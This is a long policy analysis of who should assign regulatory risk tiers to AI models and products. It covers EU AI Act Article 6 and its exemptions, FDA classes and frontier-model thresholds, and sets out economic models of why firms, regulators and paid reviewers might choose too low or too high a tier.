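# Who decides the risk tier of an AI model or product: developer, regulator or accredited third party

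## Risk tiers and the three parties who can assign them

A risk tier is a legal or company-defined category that determines which duties apply to an AI model or product. Governments use tiers because "AI" covers both spam filters and systems that might help someone build a weapon, and a single set of rules would be too heavy for the first or too light for the second. Three parties can assign the tier: the company that built the model or product, a public regulator, or an accredited third party, which may instead check the company's choice. An accredited third party is a private reviewer that a public authority has approved and that the firm under review usually pays.

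*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance how developers will respond. People can argue indefinitely about the probability and severity of a harm, and a tier ends the argument by setting a threshold beyond which consequences follow. In the memo's example, risk managers might accept an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. If a system crosses the threshold, the developer must do what the tier prescribes, such as adding content guardrails or halting deployment.

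Assigning the wrong tier is worse than most later mistakes because every later step depends on the tier. If a vendor puts a hiring tool in a lenient tier when it belongs in a strict one, nobody tests it against the strict tier's requirements, because on paper they don't apply. Good tests and competent inspectors can't make up for this. Unlike a botched test, which leaves a report that someone can reread, a tier that is too low can leave no record unless the law requires the vendor to document its reasoning.

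### Three bodies of law

The 2024 EU AI Act bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency from certain others and leaves the rest unregulated, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026). For sensitive uses such as hiring, the provider (whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) applies the risk criteria itself. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, after a postponement that included an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

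The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 generic types of medical device into three classes, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. A manufacturer looks up the type that matches its device, AI software included, and can pay for a formal determination if unsure. Requirements increase from general controls in Class I to premarket approval in Class III. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* explains that federal law automatically puts a device with no counterpart from before 1976 into Class III.

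Frontier-model laws cover the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted them, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including publishing a framework in which they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

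### Four steps and one hiring tool

The question of who classifies an AI product covers four separate tasks: writing the criteria, applying them to the product, checking that the product meets its tier's requirements, and later correcting the tier if it is wrong. A company that sells software for reading job applications and ranking the applicants can serve as an example.

EU legislators wrote the criteria for the high-risk tier. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Applying the criteria means checking a tool's documentation against them and deciding whether the tool meets them. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples. A ranking tool is high-risk even where recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. An interview scheduler from the same vendor would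 not be high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task and has no part in choosing anyone.

Checking a product is separate from assigning its tier. The EU AI Act calls this check conformity assessment, and either the provider or an outside body does it, depending on the product. Passing or failing the assessment does not show whether a tool is in the right tier. Correcting the tier comes last, usually after the product is on sale. Under *Article 80* of the Act, a market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products already on the market) can re-examine a "not high-risk" verdict and order the provider to comply. That power took effect on 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the classification rules for hiring tools, so authorities have not yet been able to use it on a hiring tool.

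Any of the four steps could go to any of the three parties. The arrangements below are invented, but each is workable.

| Step | Developer | Regulator | Accredited third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | The vendor's own policy puts every tool that scores people in a "sensitive" tier | Legislators or an agency list applicant ranking as high-risk | A certification body publishes a scheme with a tier for hiring tools |
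| Applying them | The vendor reads the list and declares its tool high-risk or exempt | An agency studies the file and rules on the tier before sale | A reviewer studies the file and certifies the tier |
| Checking the requirements | The vendor tests the tool and signs a declaration | Agency staff test the tool | A reviewer tests the tool and issues a certificate |
| Correcting a wrong tier | The vendor learns that clients use its scheduler to reject people, and moves it up | An authority follows up a complaint and overrules the vendor | An auditor finds the error in a yearly review and withdraws the certificate |

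Actual laws divide the work of assigning a tier among the parties. The FDA wrote the criteria and has already applied them to whole types of device, which leaves the manufacturer to match its product to a type. In California, legislators set the computing threshold, but a large developer writes and applies the capability thresholds in its own framework. "Self-classification" covers only applying the criteria, and a company that also writes them has much more discretion than one that applies criteria set by statute. The steps can also depend on each other. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, AI inside a regulated product is high-risk only if that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, so an existing assessment requirement helps determine the tier.

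In their memo, Caputo and colleagues argue that AI companies are well suited to managing risk because they have the expertise and are closest to the technology, but that the public and its governments should decide how much risk society accepts. The second claim is about who should write the criteria. Who should apply them to a particular model is a separate question, and closeness to the technology matters more there. Caputo and colleagues are less sure about that question. They expect competition to tempt companies to cut corners, think outside auditors and government mandates would reduce the temptation without removing it, and warn that industry can capture both auditors and regulators. The experts whom the Oxford group convened agreed that the present mix is probably not the best one, but did not settle on an alternative.

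### Products and general models

Laws tier products by what they are for. The first two questions in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* are whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. FDA classification similarly depends on a device's intended use and its indications for use. In the FDA's example, a scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and a label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" gives it a more specialised indication.

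The hiring examples show how much a product's risk tier depends on its stated purpose. Software that suggests changes to a job seeker's own CV, and shows them to nobody else, falls outside the high-risk category. Software that organises incoming CVs into a searchable database falls within the hiring category but qualifies for an exemption. If the vendor adds a score for each applicant, the product is high-risk. Much of the code could be the same in all three. The provider writes the statement of purpose and applies the criteria to it, so it could make a mistake or steer the result at either step.

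The same general-purpose language model can draft letters, rank applicants and answer questions about chemistry, so legislators have tiered such models by scale or capability rather than by intended purpose. The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also place a model in the top tier by its own decision. California sets its threshold ten times higher and counts computing used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run.

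The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Measures closer to risk, which is what legislators care about, are less certain. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and others can verify the figure. Evaluators can generally measure capabilities only once the model exists and with much less precision, and risk is even harder to measure.

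The choice of decider matters more when a tier depends on a model's capabilities than when it depends on compute. Honest people with the same training records should arrive at roughly the same compute figure, so what matters in practice is who can see the records. Capability results depend on which tests the evaluator picks and how hard they push the model, so even honest evaluators may well disagree. California's legislators left some room for outside checks by requiring the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly advice on the law's definitions, whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

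A ranking tool built on a general model falls under both schemes. The model's developer is responsible for the model's tier, and the vendor is responsible for the tool's. If either tier is wrong, getting the other right does not fix it.

### Two directions of error, two kinds of cause

Under-classification means placing a model or product in a lower tier than the criteria require, and over-classification means placing it in a higher one. Under-classification harms applicants whom a badly tested ranking tool rejects. Over-classification burdens the vendor with duties it did not owe and makes customers wait longer or pay more.

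Both terms apply to classifications judged against the criteria as written, but the criteria can themselves be too broad. According to a recital in the EU's 2026 amending regulation, the old definition of a "safety component" risked extending high-risk status further than the Act's risk-based approach justified. A provider that followed the old definition had not over-classified anything, and legislators fixed the problem by rewriting the definition. Vague criteria also cause true misclassification. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies facing an uncertain definition may overcomply out of caution or undercomply without meaning to.

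Measurement error has a similar effect. To guard against it, Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers that move borderline systems up a tier, with wider buffers where measurement is poorer and where the tier is more severe. A buffer reduces the number of systems placed too low, but it also places some higher than a perfect measurement would.

The cause of a wrong tier matters as much as its direction. It can be an honest error, where the decider misapplies the criteria, or a strategic choice, where the decider picks the tier for its consequences and then looks for a reading that fits. Honest errors are easy to make. The Commission's own hiring page describes the CV-organising tool as performing a narrow procedural task, which is point (a) of the exemption, but then cites point (d), which concerns preparatory tasks. That slip does not change the tier, but others would.

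The two causes call for different remedies. Worked examples and clearer wording help providers that want to classify correctly but do little about those that don't. Under the AI Act, a provider whose tool turns out to be high-risk gets time to comply and faces a fine if it misses the deadline, but if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the tool to avoid the requirements, the misclassification is itself grounds for a fine. California's law similarly bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Proof is the weak point of both laws, because where the criteria are vague, a strategic choice and an honest mistake can leave much the same paperwork.

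### Licensing frontier developers

The stakes are highest when the tier determines whether a developer may proceed at all. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper written by people from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raises this possibility. It considers voluntary certification, penalties from a supervisory authority and, as the most preventive option, requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps even to develop one. Aviation, drug manufacturing and banking already require licences. The paper considers licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, so someone has to identify those activities before licensing starts.

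*Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier models as those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult to apply, because someone must estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous to learn whether the rules cover it. If the licence is for development, they must do so before there is a finished model to test. Some of its authors preferred to cover any project that pushes beyond existing capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than systems already in use. The appendix also considers a fixed compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations. This is simple, and a developer can apply it before training, but better algorithms would let models below the threshold grow more capable over time.

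The white paper outlined four categories for models that had been through a risk assessment. Models in the lowest category, with no severe risk, would need no extra restrictions, while those in the highest, with severe risk that nobody can reliably mitigate, could not be deployed. One category in between was for models in which assessors had found no severe risk but remained notably unsure. These would be monitored more closely, for perhaps twelve months, and could then move to a lower category. The developer would carry out the assessment and outside experts would scrutinise it. The white paper left open which public body should have the final say, and raised the concern that a regulator short of expertise would end up depending on the companies it was supposed to judge.

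Three years later, a version of the idea appeared in a US Senate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators had drafted the bill to impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. To block a model as unsafe, an agency would first have to find that it is unsafe, and could base that finding on its own tests or the developer's.

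## What each decider gains from choosing the wrong tier

A vendor that wrongly declares its hiring tool exempt from the high-risk tier avoids the cost of that tier for as long as nobody catches the error. A small model shows when this pays. Let C be the cost of complying with the higher tier, p the probability that an authority detects a wrong low tier, and F the fine. A vendor that classifies its tool correctly pays C. A vendor that under-classifies pays nothing if nobody notices, but if an authority does, it pays the fine and must then comply anyway, for a total of F + C. Under-classification is cheaper on average when p(F + C) is less than C, which rearranges to

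pF < (1 − p)C.

The left side is the expected fine and the right side is the expected saving. The two are equal at the break-even probability

p* = C / (C + F).

A vendor that cares only about money will choose too low a tier if the chance of detection is below p*. This is a simple case of the theory of how large a penalty should be when authorities catch only some offenders, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005) survey in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*.

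### The break-even point under the EU AI Act

Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated C for the European Commission in their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They put the first-year cost of one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a 50-person firm with no quality management system (documented procedures for building and checking its products). The estimate is old, but the appliedAI Institute for Europe still relied on it in 2026 in *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German startups.

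Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps the fine, F, for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two caps, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. It can expect to save money by under-classifying unless the probability of being caught exceeds 59% at the low end of the cost range, or 68% at the high end. Large firms face the higher cap, so a firm with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €30 million, and a detection probability of about 1% is enough to deter it.

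The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept both ceilings on fines unchanged but extended the use of whichever is lower to small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million.

| Firm | Maximum fine | Break-even probability p* |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, €5 million turnover | €150,000 | 59% to 68% |
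| Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover, before the 2026 amendment | €15 million | 1.4% to 2.1% |
| Same firm after the amendment | €3 million | 6.7% to 9.6% |
| Large firm, €1 billion turnover | €30 million | 0.7% to 1.1% |

The table uses the same C throughout to isolate the effect of the fine. Larger firms would pay more to comply, which would raise their break-even points somewhat.

It also assumes the maximum fine, which overstates the law's deterrent effect, because authorities must prove intent before they can fine a firm for the misclassification itself. If they could prove intent in one in ten detected cases, the large firm's expected fine on detection would fall to €3 million and its break-even point would rise to between 6.7% and 9.6%. If they could never prove it, the break-even point would be 100%, because a firm could under-classify, wait for someone to object, comply by the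 deadline and pay no more than an honest competitor.

Enforcement policy also affects what a firm gains from choosing too low a tier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe urges German authorities to recognise good-faith efforts and treat fines as a last resort, which would help confused startups but also lower the expected fine for under-classification. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises most AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same company, can now close a case if the firm makes binding commitments to comply. It can also charge a firm that defies its orders up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €137,000 a day for a firm with €1 billion in annual turnover. That penalty gives a firm a strong reason to comply once caught, but little reason to classify correctly beforehand.

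### How solid the cost estimate is

Renda and colleagues based their figures on interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described what a 100-person company would pay to launch a medical device in the EU. Six of the eleven people who responded at a workshop considered his figures the most realistic. The researchers scaled them down for smaller firms by assuming that half of most set-up and audit costs do not depend on size. They priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts thought too low for AI specialists. They counted the cost of meeting the Act's technical requirements separately.

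For a hiring tool, the estimate is too high in that it includes audits by a notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess conformity. Among the Act's sensitive uses, only biometric systems can currently need these audits. Without them, the total is about €156,000 to €231,000, and the small firm's break-even point falls to between 51% and 61%. Firms that already have a quality management system would also pay less, about €159,000 to €202,000 with the audits included.

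Other estimates are higher. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that costs would rise by 34% if firms had to comply before technical standards were ready, which would put the small firm's break-even point at 66% to 74%. The 34% came from a survey of companies that had signed the Commission's voluntary AI Pact. It matches the survey responses if officials counted the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. The average among those who gave a figure is about 57%. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece hostile to the Act, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, most of it for certification.

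None of these changes on its own lowers the small firm's break-even point below 50% or raises the large firm's above 2%. The gap comes from the fine, and no plausible revision of C would close it.

### Delay and withdrawal

Renda and colleagues acknowledged that waiting for certification costs a company money but did not estimate how much. Delay matters a good deal here because a firm that under-classifies avoids it. If complying before launch costs a firm D in lost profit, the break-even probability becomes (C + D)/(C + F), which exceeds 100% when D is larger than F. For the small firm, this means that if delay would cost more than €150,000, under-classification pays even when the authority catches every case.

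By contrast, the risk of withdrawal lowers the small firm's break-even point. An authority can order a non-compliant product off the market, and if that would cost the firm €1 million, the break-even point falls from 59–68% to 16–22%, leaving delay aside. A few months without sales would probably hurt a single-product vendor more than the fine. Rejected applicants might also sue, and clients might leave once they hear of the case. The AI Office must publish its decisions with the firm's name.

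Claiming an exemption costs little. European Commission officials estimate that registering an exempt product costs about €100, or two and a half hours of work.

### Why a developer might aim too high

Some firms may over-classify because they fear that the authority will make a mistake. Suppose a firm correctly puts its product in the low tier, the authority examines 20% of such products, and it wrongly finds 10% of those to be high-risk. The firm then has a 2% chance of paying F + C. For the small firm, that is an expected cost of under €10,000, far less than the cost of complying. For the €1 billion firm, if the mistaken finding carried the maximum fine, the expected cost is about €600,000, roughly two to three times C, so the firm would save money by putting its product in the high-risk tier. A fine big enough to deter large firms from under-classifying can therefore lead them to over-classify,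 although the need to prove intent reduces this danger.

A higher tier may also help sell the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose business customers bear costs when its AI is unsafe and will therefore pay more for a safer one. In that model, competition among the customers generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This gives a vendor a reason to accept the strict tier and advertise it, provided customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, which they often can't. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) cites research in which makers of healthier food disclosed nutrition information voluntarily and others often didn't, and predicts that AI sellers will be similarly selective about which benchmark results they publish. The financial reward for a stricter tier may also be small. The appliedAI Institute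 for Europe found no difference in private funding between startups in different tiers, though it did not test why.

Finally, an established firm may benefit if the strict tier also covers its competitors. Under the cost assumptions in Renda and colleagues, first-year compliance costs €2,600 to €4,000 per employee at a 100-person company and €18,000 to €25,000 per employee at a ten-person company. Some companies interviewed for the study said they might avoid building regulated AI products. A large vendor that calls its own tool high-risk, and persuades clients and authorities to treat all similar tools the same way, pays C but may have several fewer rivals.

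### When self-reporting saves money

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) provides the classic economic argument for letting developers classify their own products despite these incentives. In its model, people who commit a harmful act can choose whether to confess to an authority. Anyone who confesses pays a charge r and is not examined. Anyone who stays silent is examined with probability p and, if found guilty, pays a larger penalty s. A guilty person confesses if r is no larger than ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, everyone guilty confesses, and the law deters as much harm as it would without self-reporting because the expected penalty is the same.

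Self-reporting saves money because the authority does not have to inspect those who confess. Suppose 300 of 1,000 factories have spilled a chemical, each inspection costs €500, the authority inspects 20% of factories, and the penalty for a spill is €10,000. Without self-reporting, the authority inspects 200 factories for €100,000. If it offers a charge of €2,000 for confessing, the 300 factories confess, and it inspects 20% of the other 700 for €70,000.

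Declaring a product high-risk resembles a confession. Substituting C for r and F + C for s turns their condition into the break-even formula above. But in their model the authority can lower the charge until confessing costs less, on average, than staying silent. In a tier system, C is the cost of the testing and documentation that the tier exists to require, so legislators can cut it only so far without defeating the tier's purpose. The European Union's 2026 regulation cuts it a little by letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system. To save more on enforcement, authorities would have to raise p or legislators would have to raise F, and the turnover cap limits F for small firms.

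The share of products that are high-risk also limits the saving. When the Commission proposed the Act, it expected this share to be 5% to 15%. At 10%, honest self-classification spares the authority only a tenth of its examinations. The appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 25.4% of 559 German AI startups as having at least one high-risk use, and a share like that would raise the saving to about a quarter. In either case, most of the remaining work is checking products whose providers say they are not high-risk. Kaplow and Shavell reached the same conclusion in a version of their model with several kinds of harmful act, where the authority should most often examine those who report no harm and need not examine those who confess to the worst acts.

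The basic model assumes that examiners never make mistakes. Without that assumption, self-reporting still saved money, but deterrence required more examinations. An examiner who recognised only 70% of wrong tiers would have to open between 84% and 97% of files to deter the small firm, because the firm's break-even point depends on how many errors are detected, not on how many files are opened.

The model also depends on people knowing what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why people don't always confess in practice: the discount for confessing may be too small, some people know they are unlikely to be caught, and others misjudge the penalty or don't realise they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that it uses a regulated chemical. All three are likely with AI tiers, and a bigger fine would do little to correct honest errors.

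### What rivals learn from a high tier

A frontier developer that announces it has built a dangerous model also tells its competitors something about its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes this problem with a formal model in which a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps outsiders defend themselves, for instance by patching software, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories that are further ahead have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

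The model also suggests that rewarding laboratories for warnings can backfire. Suppose half of the laboratories with evidence of danger are far ahead. These laboratories lose 4 units if a rival accelerates, and the others lose 1. The rival gains from accelerating only if there is at least a 30% chance that the laboratory is far ahead. The cost of preparing a warning is evenly distributed between 0 and 10 units. If a warning benefits the laboratory by 2.5 units, Ding's formulas imply that 9% of the leading laboratories and 21% of the others will issue one, and that the rival will accelerate after 40% of warnings. Doubling the benefit to 5 doubles all three percentages. Because there are twice as many warnings and each is twice as likely to make the rival accelerate, four times as many warnings lead to acceleration.

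Ding writes about warnings rather than tiers, but a public declaration that a model has reached a developer's top capability level would carry much the same information. A confidential report to a regulator would carry less, and in Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes the rival less likely to accelerate after a given public warning. There is little direct evidence. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI soon expanded its cybersecurity access programme. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. The result also doesn't hold for every race. If the leader were too far ahead to catch, news of its progress would discourage the rival.

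### What a regulator gains or avoids

A regulator pays neither the compliance cost nor the fine, but its officials can take the blame for a bad decision. A common argument in debates about drug approval is that harm from a product officials let through is visible, while the benefits of a product they held back are hard to see. Suppose officials expect nine times as much blame for putting a harmful product in a low tier as for putting a harmless one in a high tier. They minimise their expected blame by choosing the high tier whenever they think the product has more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If they expected equal blame for both errors, the threshold would be 50%.

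This argument fits some AI products better than others. If a model helps someone build a weapon, people will ask who classified it. But the harm from a biased hiring tool is spread across thousands of applicants, most of whom never learn why they were rejected. The vendor knows what a delay has cost and can complain to a minister. Such lobbying makes the cost of a high tier more visible to officials than the harm to applicants, so they may favour the low tier. A short-staffed agency may also favour it, because each high-tier product adds to its supervisory work.

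Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that regulators may prefer to classify a system as high-risk so that they can scrutinise it more closely. They expect providers to resist and say providers may manipulate the features the regulator measures, which the paper calls "risk hacking". They also note that the Commission has never set out a specific method for calculating risk, which leaves providers free to choose a convenient one. The paper reasons from incentives and does not measure how either side behaves, so the direction of regulators' bias remains an open question.

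Regulators also know less than developers do, and often have to ask them. The Commission's 34% figure, for example, rested on answers from companies that would benefit if officials believed compliance was expensive. Regulators can test the product instead, but *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that even well-designed tests have limits if the regulator sees only the product's outputs. The paper considers a regulator that charges an entry fee and issues licences whose value depends on test results, so that providers who know they will fail stay away. It proves that such a scheme can keep out every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only under a strict condition, which is roughly that any random mixture of non-compliant products must itself be non-compliant.

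Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a hiring tool must be at least 80% accurate for both men and women. One model scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a vendor that picks between them at random for each applicant averages 82.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model. If the regulator banned every result that such a mixture can produce, it would also reject an honest vendor whose single model scores 82.5% for both groups. Singh and colleagues study whether products meet requirements, but a regulator that used test results to assign tiers would face the same problem and would have to accept some under-classification or some over-classification.

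### What a paid reviewer stands to lose

The vendor pays the accredited reviewer and may take its business elsewhere after a strict ruling. At the audit prices in Renda and colleagues, a client that pays €9,000 a year for an audit is worth €90,000 in fees over ten years. If insisting on the high tier carries a 50% chance of losing that client, it costs the reviewer €45,000 on average. If a wrong low tier has a 5% chance of coming to light, strictness is the more profitable choice only if each discovery would cost the reviewer more than €900,000. Losing its accreditation, and with it all its other clients, could easily cost a large reviewer that much. A small reviewer that depends on one or two vendors has less to lose. Field evidence on auditors paid by the firms they inspect suggests that the temptation to be lenient is real.

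A reviewer can also profit from choosing a tier that is too high. If the same company assigns the tier and carries out the audits that the tier requires, it earns about €51,000 to €79,000 in initial audit and review fees, plus €9,000 a year, when it puts a 50-person vendor in the high tier. Whether such a company leans high or low depends largely on how easily the vendor can switch to a more lenient reviewer. A public authority could remove the reviewer's fear of losing the client by assigning reviewers to vendors, and remove the extra fees by giving the audits to a different company.

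## How providers classify their own AI products under the EU AI Act

Article 6 of the EU AI Act sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. One covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. The other covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. The provider checks both before it puts the product on the market, and no authority has to agree with the result. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article 6 with the changes legislators made in July 2026.

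Legislators gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain Article 6 with worked examples. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late. Consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software vendor. No final version had been reported by early December. Uuk (2026) did not include one in a list of recent developments under the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, dated 24 November.

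Even the Commission's final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Article 80 requires market surveillance authorities to judge disputed exemptions partly by those guidelines.

### AI in regulated products

The product route applies when two conditions are both met. The AI must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. Annex I lists laws on toys, lifts, pressure equipment, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods. A tool that ranks job applicants does not fall under this route because none of those laws covers hiring software.

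Whether an AI system is a "safety component" is harder to settle. The Act has two tests, and meeting either is enough. A system meets the safety-function test if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, like a vision system that stops a robot when someone walks into its cell. A system meets the failure test if a malfunction would endanger someone, whatever the system's purpose. The European Commission rates the provider's control over the result as high for the safety-function test, because the provider writes the statement of purpose, and lower for the failure test, where the evidence is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail.

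The Commission uses a household gas appliance to illustrate what counts as a safety component. AI that tunes the burner to save fuel is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is efficiency. AI that only learns when the family wants the heating on is not, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill. The provider can't change the burner software's status by describing it differently in the manual.

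In July 2026, the European Union's amending regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control no longer counts as one. A product that needs outside assessment only because of radio interference, for example, no longer meets the second condition. But legislators kept the failure test and gave it priority over the new exclusions, so the burner software is still a safety component. In its May draft, the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way. The amendment therefore gives legal force to a non-binding interpretation and probably moves few products out of the tier by itself.

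Legislators made a larger change for machinery, moving it to the part of Annex I where the sector's own law sets the duties. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer still uses Article 6 to decide whether the AI in a machine is high-risk.

### How a medical device class decides the AI tier

For medical software, one classification can settle another. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer places its device in class I, IIa, IIb or III, and Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or IIb if it tracks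 vital signs whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I.

A manufacturer of medical device software needs a notified body for class IIa and above, but declares conformity itself for ordinary class I software. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, high-risk status depends on whether the product must undergo third-party assessment, so AI software in class IIa, IIb or III is high-risk, while AI software in class I is high-risk only if it has a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission describes the Act as building on the sector's risk classes without changing them.

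How a manufacturer markets an AI app that predicts a user's fertile days can determine whether the app is high-risk, even if the predictions are identical. An app marketed to help people conceive is class I under Rule 11 and stays out of the high-risk tier, but marketing it as a contraceptive puts it in class IIb under Rule 15 and makes it high-risk.

Because of this link, a manufacturer that misclassifies its device can also get the AI tier wrong. A notified body reviewing a class IIa device may object that it belongs in class IIb, but that correction does not change the AI tier, because both classes are high-risk under the AI Act. The AI tier depends on the boundary between class I and class IIa, and a manufacturer that wrongly chooses class I does not have to show its product to a notified body.

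### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers only the uses it names within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission can amend the list through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block.

An applicant-ranking tool is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, under recruitment, even if recruiters can override it. As the European Commission explains, human involvement doesn't change what a product is for. It matters only later, when a vendor tries to show that its product does only procedural or preparatory work.

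Under the draft, a vendor also can't avoid high-risk classification just by splitting the tool into parts. Suppose it sells one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the vacancy and a third that sorts the results. Each might look harmless alone, but if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, they count as one system, and an exemption that fits one module no longer applies. The Commission extends this to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

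Under the draft, "recruitment" also includes steps that take place before anyone applies. A tool that searches social media for people who match a recruiter's criteria is high-risk, even though the recruiter chose the criteria. A tool that selects which users see a job advertisement is also high-risk, because people who never see it can't apply.

### The four exemptions and the profiling exception

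Article 6(3) exempts a product with an Annex III use if it meets any one of four conditions. These exemptions don't extend to the product route, so a maker of class IIa medical software can't claim one to leave the tier that its device class put it in. The ranking tool fails all four:

- **A narrow procedural task.** Software that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for qualifies. Software that scores files, or labels them "useful" and "less useful", makes a value judgement and does not. The ranking tool scores people.
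- **Improving the result of a completed human activity.** Software that flags contradictions in a finished report qualifies, but software that puts forward a substantially different answer does not. The ranking tool does its work before a recruiter has decided anything.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** Software may compare completed assessments with earlier ones and point out discrepancies for a person to review. It may not infer criteria from past decisions and propose a new assessment, which is what a ranking tool trained on past hires does.
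- **A preparatory task.** Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions qualifies. Software that recommends an outcome in the case at hand does not, and a ranking is a recommendation about each applicant.

Even if the vendor could satisfy one of these conditions, its product would still be high-risk, because an Annex III product that profiles people always is. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by their CVs fits that definition. Sorting people by age or height doesn't necessarily count as profiling, because it can be done without judging or predicting anything about them.

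Small changes to a product can move it across the line, as pairs of examples in the Commission's draft show.

| Product | Result | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Writes job descriptions from qualifications that a recruiter supplies | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Writes job descriptions and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | Affects who can get the job |
| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in completed decisions |
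| Looks for deviations in hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters who made them | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Confirms an applicant's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | Gives a factual yes or no |
| Combines records and online activity into a risk score for each applicant | High-risk | Profiles the applicants |
| Advertises the company as a good place to work | Outside Annex III | No actual vacancy |
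| Chooses which users see an advertisement for a vacancy | High-risk | Controls who learns of the job |

The recruiter-auditing tool is the least intuitive case because it profiles the recruiters, not the applicants. Without that profiling, its comparison of past decisions might have qualified for an exemption. A vendor that checked only for profiling of applicants would misclassify the tool by mistake.

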